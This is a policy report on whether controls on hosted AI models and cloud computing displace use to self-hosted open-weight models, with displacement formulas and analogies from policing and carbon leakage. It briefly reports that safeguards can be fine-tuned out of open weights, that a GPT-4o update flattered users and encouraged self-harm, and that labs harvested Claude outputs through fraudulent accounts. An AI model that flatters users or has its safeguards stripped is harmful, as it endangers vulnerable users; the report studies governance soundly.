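# Do controls on AI models and cloud computing push development toward self-hosting?

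## Hosted models, self-hosting and how displacement is measured

A hosted model is an AI model that runs on its provider's machines. People use it over the internet through a chat page or an API, a programming interface that lets other software send it requests and receive answers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters (the "weights", a very large file of numbers), so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them. Self-hosting means running a model on machines that the user owns or fully controls, without going through the model's developer.

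Governments and AI companies increasingly decide who may use the strongest hosted models and who may rent large amounts of computing power. Critics of these controls expect people who lose access to switch to open-weight models on private servers that nobody monitors. Defenders think the most capable systems will still need computing power on a scale that governments can control. Much of the dispute is about how many people will switch to self-hosting and how much more harm they can do as a result.

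### What a provider can do with a hosted model

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gave its name to controlled hosting, in which a developer lets people use a model without giving them a copy of the model file. Shevlane divides the restrictions into use controls and controls on modification and reproduction. Use controls govern who may use the model, for what and how often. Some are built into the software, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, and others are procedures, such as vetting customers. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from altering the model or building their own version of it. Without them, users could soon undo the use controls, for example by retraining the model to stop refusing requests.

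Shevlane's main example is GPT-3, an early language model from the US company OpenAI. OpenAI sorted its customers' projects into ones it considered generally safe (extracting keywords from a passage), ones it banned (spam) and ones it judged case by case (writing social media posts). It could enforce these categories because every request passed through its servers, which let it monitor requests, limit their number, cut off customers who broke the rules and change the rules later.

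Publishing only part of a model does not achieve the same thing. Microsoft researchers released a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its output was often offensive. Users who found a replacement for that code online had a working chatbot. Shevlane argues that this kind of know-how cannot be shared in an amount that allows the good uses but prevents the bad ones.

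Once the weights run on someone else's machine, the provider loses most of these powers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes these losses. Filters that screen requests and answers sit outside the model, so the user can switch them off. The developer cannot check who the customer is, monitor traffic or take the model back. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version, but it cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that people download more than 3 million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

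Developers have some indirect ways to learn how self-hosted models are used. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists identifying marks in a model's output or weights, monitoring of publicly hosted modified versions, and inference from the abuse that providers detect on comparable hosted systems. These methods can reveal a kind of misuse, but they miss most individual users.

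A downloaded model can still have safeguards, though, because the refusals its developer trained into it are part of the weights. These refusals are much easier to remove from an open-weight model than from a closed one, but *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes the danger to highly motivated malicious actors, since many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove them. People also self-host for reasons unrelated to controls. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, mention privacy for sensitive data, a model version that stays fixed, freedom to adapt the model and, for some, lower long-run cost. Growth in self-hosting after a control is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the control caused it.

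### Using, adapting and training

People who say that controls drive "AI development" onto private servers group together three activities with very different needs: using a model, adapting it, and training a new one. A software firm that builds a product on a hosted model is commonly called a developer, even though it trains no models.

Running a large model takes expensive hardware, but the hardware can be bought. Solaiman and colleagues estimated that, at early-2025 prices, the chips needed to run Llama 3.1 405B, then among the best open-weight models, would cost at least about $200,000 at reduced numerical precision and $300,000 at the original precision, not including servers. Their minimum for DeepSeek v3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was $256,000. Small models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate a larger one could run on a personal computer.

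Adapting a model usually means fine-tuning, a short round of further training on new examples. Fine-tuning all of Llama 3.1 405B takes about four times as much memory as loading it, though methods that change only a small part of the model need less. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, that a model's safeguards can be removed in minutes with a few dozen training examples. Customers don't need the weights to adapt a model, since a provider can vet their request and fine-tune a hosted model for them.

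Training a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence, is different from using or fine-tuning an existing model. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes data centres that house tens of thousands of AI accelerators, the specialised chips on which developers train and run such models. A control could thus push a great deal of use and fine-tuning onto private machines while frontier training stayed where it was. People who disagree about whether development has moved to self-hosting may therefore both be right about the facts.

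### Controls on models and controls on computing

Access controls are rules, public or private, on who may use a hosted model or which of its functions. For example, OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that automated classifiers monitor traffic to GPT-5.3-Codex, a February 2026 coding model, for signs of suspicious activity and send high-risk requests to the less capable GPT-5.2. Affected users can regain access to the stronger model by verifying their identity. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this approach as a shift from restricting what models do to verifying who uses them, and contrasted it with that of Anthropic, which was then giving only about 40 organisations access to its Mythos Preview model. OpenAI's checks have since become stricter. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that from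 September 2026 individual members of the trusted access programme need a hardware-backed passkey (a sign-in credential tied to a physical device) as well as a government ID check. Suspending a model, as happened with Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, is also an access control.

Compute controls are rules on who may buy or rent large amounts of AI computing power. Heim and colleagues discuss Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. Under the order, US cloud companies were to verify who their foreign customers were and who owned them (know-your-customer checks), and to report when those customers trained highly capable models. The US rule of November 2026 on remote computing is another compute control. Heim and colleagues propose that cloud companies go beyond checks and reports and refuse computing power to customers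 who break the rules.

The two families of controls apply to different businesses. Heim and colleagues' scheme does not cover services that offer a ready-made model, so a firm could pass every check on computing power and still lose its API account, or fail a check and keep the account. *The Open-Weight Paradox* favours compute controls, arguing that if the real weakness is that people can reconfigure and run models outside any verifiable oversight, controls should target the machines rather than the circulation of files. But Heim and colleagues warn that unless many countries adopt such controls, AI work will move to jurisdictions with laxer oversight.

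### Where a blocked user can go

A user who loses access to a hosted model has at least seven courses open, and only two of them are self-hosting.

| Destination | Who can still see or stop the use | Self-hosting? |
|---|---|---|
| An older or weaker model from the same provider | The same provider | No |
| A rival's hosted model | The rival | No |
| An open-weight model on a serving platform | The platform | No |
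| An open-weight model on rented machines | The machines' owner, in part | Yes |
| An open-weight model on the user's own machines | Normally nobody | Yes |
| Unauthorised resale of the hosted model | The provider, who sees the reseller's account | No |
| Nowhere: the user gives up the activity | No use remains | No |

A serving platform is a third-party company that runs open-weight models for its customers. The model's developer is not involved. The platform holds the customer's account and handles the requests, so it could filter, log and refuse them much as the original provider did, but it may choose not to.

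Solaiman and colleagues count a rented cloud machine as self-hosting, which seems right as long as the customer decides what runs on it. But the cloud company still owns the machine, and Heim and colleagues judge that it can probably tell training from ordinary use and estimate how much computing a job consumes, using billing records and basic technical data it already holds. It cannot see finer details, such as what data went into the training, without access to the customer's code and data. So a self-hosted model is not necessarily unmonitored, and only the fifth row of the table fully matches what the critics fear.

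How many people take each route depends partly on what they need. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) defines an adequate substitute relative to a task, so a model might be adequate for finding software vulnerabilities but not for carrying out an intrusion unaided. Commey argues that withholding a model delays only those who lack another route to a comparable capability, such as open weights, theft, access through intermediaries or rival releases. When OpenAI set up its identity checks, it predicted in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that many models with strong cyber abilities, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available.

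### How much displacement cancels a control

Displacement is activity that a control removes from the regulated channel and that reappears in another. The displacement rate, D, is the share of the removed activity that reappears because of the control. Take the simplest case, in which self-hosting is the only place it can reappear, and let r be the harm that a unit of this self-hosted use does, relative to a unit of the hosted use that the control removed. If the control removes H units of hosted use, and a unit of hosted use does one unit of harm, then

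change in total harm = −H + (H × D × r) = −H × (1 − D × r).

Total harm falls only if D × r is below 1. Suppose hosted use falls by 100 units and 30 of them reappear on self-hosted machines. D is then 0.3, so the control increases total harm only if r, the harm of self-hosted use relative to the hosted use it replaced, is more than 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3. The control removes 100 units of harm and creates 60 if r is 2, or 150 if r is 5. The break-even value of r is 2 if half the use reappears and 10 if only a tenth does. This calculation is the report's own, not a result from the literature on AI controls.

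The figure of 3.3 assumes that the other 70 units do no harm anywhere, which favors the control. Suppose instead that 40 of them go to a rival's hosted model, where they do as much harm as before, and only 30 disappear. The control then reduces total harm only if 0.4 + (0.3 × r) < 1, and it increases total harm once r exceeds 2. In general, a control reduces total harm only if the share going to each destination times the relative harm there, summed over all destinations, is less than 1.

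A second complication is that r combines the effect of moving with differences in which users move. Suppose the 30 units belonged to people who did 90 percent of the harm on the hosted model. The control would backfire if they became more than about 11 percent more harmful after moving. The break-even r is still 3.3, but nearly all of it comes from which users moved. If the movers were instead hospitals and law firms that did 3 percent of the harm, they would have to become about 33 times as harmful. Researchers cannot use counts of downloads or requests to distinguish these cases. r also need not exceed 1, because a self-hosted model may be weaker than the hosted one, which could offset the loss of oversight.

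D also changes with time. In Commey's model, each actor finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate λ, so the chance of having found one after t years is 1 − e^(−λt). An actor's λ is the sum of the rates for all the routes open to it. Commey assumes a baseline rate of 0.70 a year for ordinary defenders. At that rate, about 6 percent would have a substitute after one month and 50 percent after a year. If actual substitution follows a similar pattern, a survey taken shortly after a cut-off will understate the eventual displacement.

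The test leaves out benefits. Some of the use that disappears will have been beneficial, so a control can reduce total harm and still eliminate benefits that outweigh that reduction.

### The same problem in policing and climate policy

Criminologists have long had to ask whether police who clear one street merely send the crime to the next. Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects*, proposed the weighted displacement quotient for this purpose. It compares crime counts in the target area (R), in a buffer zone where displaced crime would show up (B), and in a comparison area that the police operation does not touch (C), before and after. In the version that appears in the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion*, with the buffer relabelled, it is

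WDQ = (B after ÷ C after − B before ÷ C before) ÷ (R after ÷ C after − R before ÷ C before).

When crime has fallen in the target area relative to the comparison area, a positive result means that the buffer zone also improved, which criminologists call diffusion of benefit. A result between 0 and −1 means that displacement was smaller than the gain. A result below −1 means that displacement wiped out the gain, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Use and Interpretation of Coefficients to Measure Displacement and Diffusion*. If every crime counts the same, D × r reaches 1 when the result is −1. Bowers and Johnson insist that one can attribute displacement to an operation only if crime fell in the target area.

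The comparison area, meaning similar people whom the control does not affect, matters a great deal for AI because nearly everything is growing. If a blocked group's hosted use falls from 200 units to 100, its self-hosted use rises from 50 to 80, and use in the comparison area stays flat at 1,000, the quotient is −0.3. If use in the comparison area instead grows from 1,000 to 1,200 over the same months, the quotient is about −0.14, because some of the rise in self-hosting would have happened anyway.

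Criminologists have also tried to put r into the calculation. Wheeler (2020), in *Amending the WDD test to incorporate harm weights*, takes a related test based on differences in counts, computes it for each type of crime, multiplies each result by a harm weight and adds them up. Larger weights increase the uncertainty. Wheeler advises against including any crime with fewer than five cases in any cell of the data, and warns that a heavy weight for murder does not make up for having only a handful of murders. The AI harms that people fear most, such as help with a biological weapon, are rare enough to fall well below that threshold, so r for those harms will have to come from judgement.

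The standard reference on how often displacement happens is Guerette and Bowers (2009), *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, which reviews 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, such as better locks and redesigned streets. Several evaluations looked for more than one form of displacement, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* breaks down the results by examination. Displacement appeared in 26 percent of the examinations and diffusion of benefit in 27 percent. Criminals shifted to another time in 36 percent of the examinations that looked for it, to other targets in 33 percent and to another place in 23 percent. In 13 studies that allowed a fuller assessment, spatial displacement was on average smaller than the gain. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits*,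 reached a similar conclusion about policing operations, as did *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, a review of interventions in larger areas.

The 26 percent figure is how often researchers saw any displacement, large or small, so it is not a value for D. It is evidence against the assumption that blocked activity always moves elsewhere, but I would not infer much more than that from it about AI.

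Moving takes effort, so crime often stays where it is. Offenders prefer places, targets and methods they know, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing notes that opportunists tend to give up, while career criminals look for another opening. Downloading a model requires no travel, although running the largest ones still takes hardware and skill. A move to self-hosting is also harder to detect. The Center warns that its figures may undercount displacement because offenders sometimes move to jurisdictions or offences for which nobody has data, and such data is normally missing for privately owned servers.

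Climate policy has a measure closer to D, called carbon leakage. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) defines it as the increase in emissions outside the countries that cut them, divided by the reduction inside those countries. Leakage above 100 percent means that the policy raises world emissions. Two of the modelling studies that the IPCC reviewed put leakage from the Kyoto Protocol at around 11 percent, while a third, with different assumptions about energy-intensive industry, produced estimates from 25 to 130 percent. Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, found a mean of about 27 percent across 25 modelling studies, with a range from −8 to 90 percent. The calculation doesn't need r because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever a factory emits it.

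Chen and colleagues also found that leakage falls by nearly 5 percentage points for each additional 10 percent of the world's emissions that a scheme covers. This suggests that an AI rule binding one provider will displace more use than a rule binding all of them, because rivals' hosted models stay available. But most of that extra displacement would go to those hosted models, where someone can still see it. A rule covering every hosted model might well lower D, while sending a larger share of the remaining displacement to private machines, where r is likely to be highest.

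## The case that controls move capability to unmonitored servers

Critics of controls share an argument, though most of them write out only part of it. In its strongest form it goes like this:

1. Controls make access to hosted models costlier, slower or less certain.
2. Models that anyone can download are good enough for most purposes.
3. Nobody can recall a model's weights after publication.
4. Users who leave take demand, money and skill to the alternative, which then improves faster.
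5. The regulator ends up with less oversight than before.

Both sides accept that published weights cannot be recalled. The other four claims are empirical, and each could hold for some users and controls but not others. The claim about oversight needs separate evidence even if the first four are true, because people who leave one hosted model may switch to another.

### What the critics offer in support

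The claim about access relies heavily on what happened to Anthropic's Fable 5. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to cut off foreign access to the model, then lifted them after a review. Gardels reports in *China's Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power* that Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, says this showed the world that America can "yank access to AI technology".

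Smaller annoyances also give people reasons to self-host. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) is a study of r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum about running open models. Members complained that providers changed their APIs without notice and broke working software. One compared heavily filtered models to "a dull knife that can't cut". Another calculated that processing 8 billion tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) at home had cost $20 in electricity, against $400 from the cheapest API. The study is good evidence of why someone might leave a hosted model, but it can't reliably show how many would, because the forum attracts people who already like open models.

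Gardels quotes David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Sacks called GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, "as good as the currently available models from OpenAI and Anthropic". The argument doesn't require open models to be that good, since a substitute only has to be adequate for the blocked user's task. The forum's members admitted that open models generally lagged behind hosted ones, and they still preferred hosted ones for efficiency. The size of the lag therefore matters less than which tasks need capabilities that open models still lack.

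The technology-law blog TechnoLlama argues that "you cannot export-control something you have released to the world". Supporters of restriction agree. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which opposes releasing the weights of frontier models, adds that people who download a model can, without the developer's knowledge, compress it to run on cheaper hardware, combine it with other models or build it into an autonomous agent. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards. Critics conclude that controls on hosted models come too late, but supporters of restriction conclude from the same facts that developers should not publish the next dangerous model.

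The critics' conclusion depends on somebody continuing to publish new open models that are good enough, a condition the numbered list leaves out. Today's downloadable models will stay available, but they will look weak compared with the hosted models of two years from now.

Vinicius Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, makes the fullest argument about oversight in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. He expects that when governments restrict access without offering a supervised alternative, people will use AI through informal channels, countries will depend more on foreign clouds, and demand will move to providers outside Western rules. Activity would then move "from partially auditable environments to ones where oversight is minimal". Gomes cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. He also cites a Gartner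 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69 percent of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. Both are evidence that people evade restrictions, but the survey covers the use of public tools, not moves to private servers.

A loss of oversight would not by itself prove that a control backfires, because that also depends on what share of use the control displaces and on the relative harm of that use.

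### Switching users and faster rivals

The argument has a static and a dynamic version. The static version concerns how many existing users will switch to self-hosting, given the models already available. The number of users who lose access, or fear losing it, limits the damage, and some of them may come back if the government lifts the control. Usage figures from the weeks after a cut-off can partly test this version.

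In the dynamic version of the argument, controls draw investment to rivals and speed up their development. The alternatives then improve for everyone, including people who never used the restricted model, and stay improved after the control is lifted. This effect can be large even if few users switch at first. In Commey's model, if a control drew enough investment into open models to raise by half the baseline rate at which ordinary defenders find a substitute, 65 percent of them would have one after a year instead of 50 percent.

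*Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) offers the best evidence for the dynamic version. It cites a study by Ernest Liu, Yingyi Liu, Alexey Makarin and Xuan Wen of the "China Rule", a 2007 US export control. Imports of the targeted goods fell in the short term, but the affected Chinese firms and their suppliers spent more on research and filed more patents in the controlled technologies. Stout thinks the chip controls have had a similar effect, and worries most that firms worldwide will settle on Chinese chips and their accompanying software. Fortune (2026) likewise suggested in June that the Fable ban might vindicate China's drive for self-sufficiency, which had picked up after the 2022 US chip controls. Neil Shah, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, told the magazine that the ban was "a great move for China".

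Most of this evidence concerns goods that a foreign country could no longer buy, which gave the blocked buyers an obvious reason to build their own. A control that blocks customers of a hosted model helps open-weight developers less directly, because they give their product away. Stout himself says that open-weight models have no revenue stream for a government to embargo. Money has to reach their developers in other ways, such as paid hosting, sales of related products or state support. As a precedent, he cites Linux, a free operating system on which companies built Android and much of the cloud industry.

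Skills move to self-hosting more easily than money does. *The Open-Weight Paradox* reports that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that its users increasingly built their own work, such as fine-tuned versions and applications, instead of only using models others had trained. A programmer who leaves a hosted model and publishes a better tool for running open ones makes it easier for others to do the same.

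The dynamic version is much harder to test than the static one. Its effects take years to appear, and researchers would have to estimate how fast Chinese and other open-weight developers would have improved without the controls.

### Why an unpredictable control may displace more than a strict one

If a control is strict but doesn't change, customers know whether they can use a model, and permitted firms can build on it without worrying about losing access. An unpredictable control gives every customer a reason to prepare for losing access, including those that never lose it.

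Suppose a firm sees a yearly chance p of losing access, would lose L dollars if that happened, and could avoid the whole loss by spending F dollars a year to keep a self-hosted model ready. The fallback pays for itself when

p × L > F.

In a hypothetical example, a provider has 1,000 business customers. A strict rule permanently bars 100 of them and guarantees access for the other 900. If 30 percent of the barred firms turn to self-hosting, that is 30 firms. An unpredictable rule bars nobody this year, but every firm now expects a 10 percent chance each year of being cut off. A self-hosted fallback that costs $150,000 a year is then worth buying for any firm that would lose more than $1.5 million from a cut-off. If a fifth of the customers are in that position, 200 firms set up self-hosted models.

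These firms may keep using the hosted model at first. But once they own the hardware, running an extra job costs little more than the electricity, so they have a reason to move everyday work onto it. Their displacement rate will also be high, because a firm that leaves by choice normally has a replacement ready, whereas a blocked user may give up.

Adding a second hosted provider would often cost less than self-hosting, but it offers little protection if the same government can cut off both providers. In 2026 the US government restricted access to top models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Hürriyet Daily News' *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* reports that the moves surprised an industry used to releasing models without government intervention. A downloaded model keeps working whatever happens to either company. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry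 letter from July 2026, makes a related argument on commercial grounds, that open weights assure customers they won't be stuck with a single provider.

Foreign governments reason much as firms do. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wrote in February that many countries developing AI were hedging in case the United States changed the rules or restricted access. This was four months before the Fable episode, which may have strengthened the hedging but did not start it. Restoring access did not remove the reason for it. In July, Fortune (2026) judged that even a temporary control had shown potential customers, especially in Europe, that they needed fallback options, and that many more American companies were now talking about open models.

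If the critics are right about this, a government could reduce the shift to unmonitored servers without loosening its rules, by publishing its criteria and giving notice before it cuts anyone off.

### Where the critics differ

Ng's main argument is that published weights are permanent. He says many nations are looking at open-weight models because "no one can take it away from them". He thinks America's closed models are still ahead of China's, but he fears America will lose influence as other countries build their products on Chinese models and receive answers that reflect Chinese values. The worry about misuse in Gardels' article comes from former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt rather than Ng. Schmidt wants developers to build open models with safeguards that malicious users can't easily remove.

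Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) raises a similar concern about national leadership, warning that domestic rules penalising open-weight models would leave other countries to lead in them. The objection is to restricting open weights, so someone could accept it and still support strict controls on hosted models.

Stout argues mainly that controls stimulate rivals, though he grants that export controls can buy time. He also wants more oversight of hosted models, because a provider can see new accounts, payments and patterns of requests long before a regulator could. His example is Anthropic's disclosure that three Chinese laboratories had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Closer oversight would presumably also slow down some honest customers, so Stout has to assume that it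 drives away fewer people than an export ban does.

Gomes relies most on the claim about lost oversight, which he limits to restrictions without a supervised alternative. He expects that if governments paired restrictions with monitored cloud services and subsidised access, more activity would stay where someone could audit it, although determined evaders would still leave. The compute controls he prefers are safeguards built into chips, with model weights circulating freely. He is concerned about poorer countries, and cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the graphics processors that AI needs. Much of the world therefore has to choose between a small model on local servers and a foreign company's API.

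Critics of compute thresholds make a version of the "good enough" claim about computing power. A compute threshold limits a rule to models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. President Biden's 2023 executive order set the threshold at 10²⁶ and the EU's AI Act at 10²⁵. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argued that fixed thresholds were likely to fail because better data and training methods kept making small models more capable. She cites Aya 23 8B, a language model that easily outperformed the older BLOOM 176B despite having 4.5 percent as many parameters. She proposed a threshold that adjusts to the models released each year, combined with an index of several measures of risk.

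Hooker concludes that thresholds miss risky models, which does not mean that they push anyone onto private servers. Her conclusion still helps the substitution argument, since a small model that escapes the threshold is also one that people can run at home. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) extends her point, warning that a model below the threshold might match those above it if its user uses more computing power on each answer, although that gain can level off. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the computing used in the original training.

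Someone can doubt that thresholds work without accepting the rest of the argument. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, concluded in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that thresholds would probably be ineffective for any rule that imposes real costs on developers. He also describes China's open-weight strategy as partly a by-product of US export controls, which supports the dynamic version of the argument. But Stout wrote his essay largely to rebut Ball, who holds that open-weight models discourage investment in frontier models.

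Controls on renting computing power have drawn the same objection. When the US government proposed know-your-customer checks for cloud companies in 2024, the consultancy XDesign told ITPro that customers might move to data centres outside the country (*US proposes new ‘know-your-customer’ restrictions on cloud providers*). It also predicted that Chinese customers would hide behind American "umbrella companies". Customers who moved to foreign data centres would escape the American checks but would still rent a cloud company's machines.

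## The case that controls still bind the most capable developers

Defenders of controls accept that nobody can police every private server. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make the fullest case for controls in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They grant that running a single copy of a trained model takes so little computing power that regulators would struggle to find the machine. They want governments to monitor training as well as use, because thieves can steal a finished model and its developer can publish it.

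The case for controls assumes that dangerous capabilities will mostly appear first in the most capable models, which few developers can afford to train. If so, controls could still bind the developers most likely to create the worst risks, no matter how many ordinary users moved to their own servers.

### Four properties of computing power

Sastry and colleagues compare computing power with the other ingredients of AI (data, algorithms and skilled people). They rate computing power as easy to detect, withhold and measure, and its supply chain as concentrated, all of which help with enforcement.

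The size of AI supercomputers helps inspectors find them. In early 2024, one could draw dozens of megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of American homes. The buildings need permits and large power connections, and by one estimate only about 140 data centres of more than 100 megawatts existed in 2023. But an inspector who finds the building still doesn't know what its chips are doing unless the owner reports it.

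Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can stop others from using it, so a regulator can deny access as a penalty. This doesn't work for published algorithms, which anyone can copy. Sastry and colleagues recall that the US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

Computing power can be measured, so a law can limit it and officials can check compliance. Heim and Egan (2023) calculated in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* that a 60-day training run of 10²⁶ operations would need at least 48,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A company with 500 of them could not truthfully claim to have completed that run in 60 days.

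The supply chain for advanced AI chips is concentrated, so governments can enforce rules through a handful of firms. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, the Taiwanese company TSMC made most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produced, and Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors. A blocked buyer had few other sellers. High-end AI chips were about one in 400,000 of all chips made in 2022, so a rule could cover them without affecting ordinary computers.

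A trained model scores low on detectability and quantifiability in the same comparison. The four properties help a regulator find the people who build a frontier model, but are little help in finding those who download one.

### What weakens the controls

According to Sastry and colleagues, governing AI through computing power works better when three conditions hold:

1. Reaching a given level of capability takes a large amount of computing power.
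2. Each unit of computing power is expensive.
3. Using a large amount of it requires a large data centre.

They admit that all three conditions are slowly weakening. Better algorithms need fewer operations, a dollar buys more operations each year, and progress in decentralised training could let developers split one run across several smaller sites. Computing power therefore becomes "somewhat less governable" every year. Because the conditions are matters of degree, their erosion gradually weakens controls but does not by itself determine when they will stop working.

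Controls might also speed up the erosion, since developers who can't get more chips have a reason to use their existing ones more efficiently. Sastry and colleagues doubt that this adds much to the strong commercial incentive developers already have. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) raises the opposite possibility, that restricting computing power could slow efficiency gains because researchers need it to test new algorithms.

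Some models escape the controls because training them takes little computing power. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundredth of the training operations of GPT-4. To address this, President Biden's executive order set a threshold a thousand times lower than the general one for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, is harder to handle this way. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the small model can have comparable ability and still stay below the threshold.

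### Absolute and relative capability

A model's absolute capability is what it can do, and its relative capability is how it compares with the best models of its day. As costs fall, more people can afford any given level of absolute capability, such as that of GPT-4 in 2023. But each year's best model may still cost too much for all but a few companies to train.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain this with two effects, which they adapted from an earlier analysis of training data, *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020). In their model, an investment of i dollars buys f_h(i) operations, and those operations produce a model with performance

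p = f_a(f_h(i)).

Better hardware and better algorithms have two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less. For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the same investment buys a better model, which helps the largest spenders too.

Suppose that efficiency triples every year and a capability requires 1,500 units of effective computing power. In year 0, a large company can afford 1,000 units, a small laboratory 10 and an individual 0.1, and their spending stays constant. The company reaches the capability in year 1, the laboratory in year 5 and the individual in year 9. But by year 5 the company has 243,000 units, still a hundred times as many as the laboratory. If the company also doubles its spending every two years, the pace that Pilz and colleagues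 cite for large investors, it has about 570 times as many by then. The dates depend heavily on the assumed rate of efficiency growth, and *The Closing Window* (2026) collects estimates ranging from 3 to 60 times a year. At ten times a year, the individual reaches the capability in year 5.

There is some evidence that performance at the frontier depends mostly on computing power, and that less capable models need less of it over time. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed scores on a broad benchmark for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to training compute, which grew by a factor of nearly 5,000 among the top models. Algorithmic improvements shared across the industry contributed a factor of only 7.5. Well below the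 frontier, the computing power that major developers needed to reach a modest fixed score fell 50-fold. The frontier result depends on a comparison of just two models, Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, and the analysis counts only training, so it misses gains from using more computing power on each answer.

The performance effect matters little when performance on a task has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a company that spends a thousand times more gains almost no accuracy. If helping someone write a convincing scam message has a similar ceiling, controls on the most capable developers will soon do little to prevent scams.

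A larger problem is that much of the harm people fear depends on a model's absolute capability. Someone who wants help with a dangerous pathogen only needs a model that is good enough, even if better ones exist. In the example, the individual still gets the capability in year 9, however far ahead the company is. A control on the company can at most affect what happens in the eight years before that.

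### What a delay is worth

For this reason, many supporters of controls say that a control only has to cause a delay. Pilz and colleagues argue that society's ability to limit the harm depends on how much time passes between a large developer discovering a dangerous capability and malicious or careless people gaining it. During that time, the developer can test the model and warn the government. Defenders can also use the stronger model, for instance to find and fix software flaws before weaker models can exploit them.

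Suppose open-weight models match a new hosted model after six months, and software companies need four months to fix the flaws it can find. If anyone can use the hosted model from the first day, attackers have up to four months to exploit unfixed flaws. If the provider admits only vetted defenders, the fixes are ready two months before attackers get an equivalent model. If open-weight models caught up in three months instead, attackers would have one month to exploit unfixed flaws, even with access restricted to defenders.

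In this example, the access control accounts for the full delay, provided that attackers have no other route to an equivalent model. But most people could not afford to train a frontier model even without any rules, so a compute control accounts only for the months it adds to the existing lag.

Under the delay argument, a control might push most blocked users to self-hosted models and still succeed, if those models stay too weak for the dangerous task until defenders have finished their fixes. In the displacement test, this lag keeps r, the relative harm of self-hosted use, low for a while. But defenders need access to the controlled models. If the control also blocks the people who maintain hospital software, that software won't get fixed during the delay.

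A delay also helps less where attack is much easier than defence. Pilz and colleagues give an example from biology: even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker one. The delay ends at once if a leading developer publishes its model's weights, because people who could never have trained the model can then run it. This argument for controls therefore depends on leading developers holding back their most dangerous models.

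### Cloud companies as intermediaries

Building a data centre for frontier training is so expensive that many AI developers rent computing power instead. Cloud companies therefore control these developers' access to chips and can check customers on a government's behalf. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that the US government require such checks, modelled on those that banks make on their customers.

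Under their scheme, the government would set a threshold of computing power. They suggested starting at about the amount used to train GPT-4, and two months later supported the executive order's higher figure of 10²⁶ operations. A cloud company would verify the identity and ultimate owners of any customer approaching the threshold, keep records, and report customers who fit a high-risk profile. It would also refuse large amounts of computing power to organisations on the Entity List, which names foreign bodies that need a licence to receive controlled American technology.

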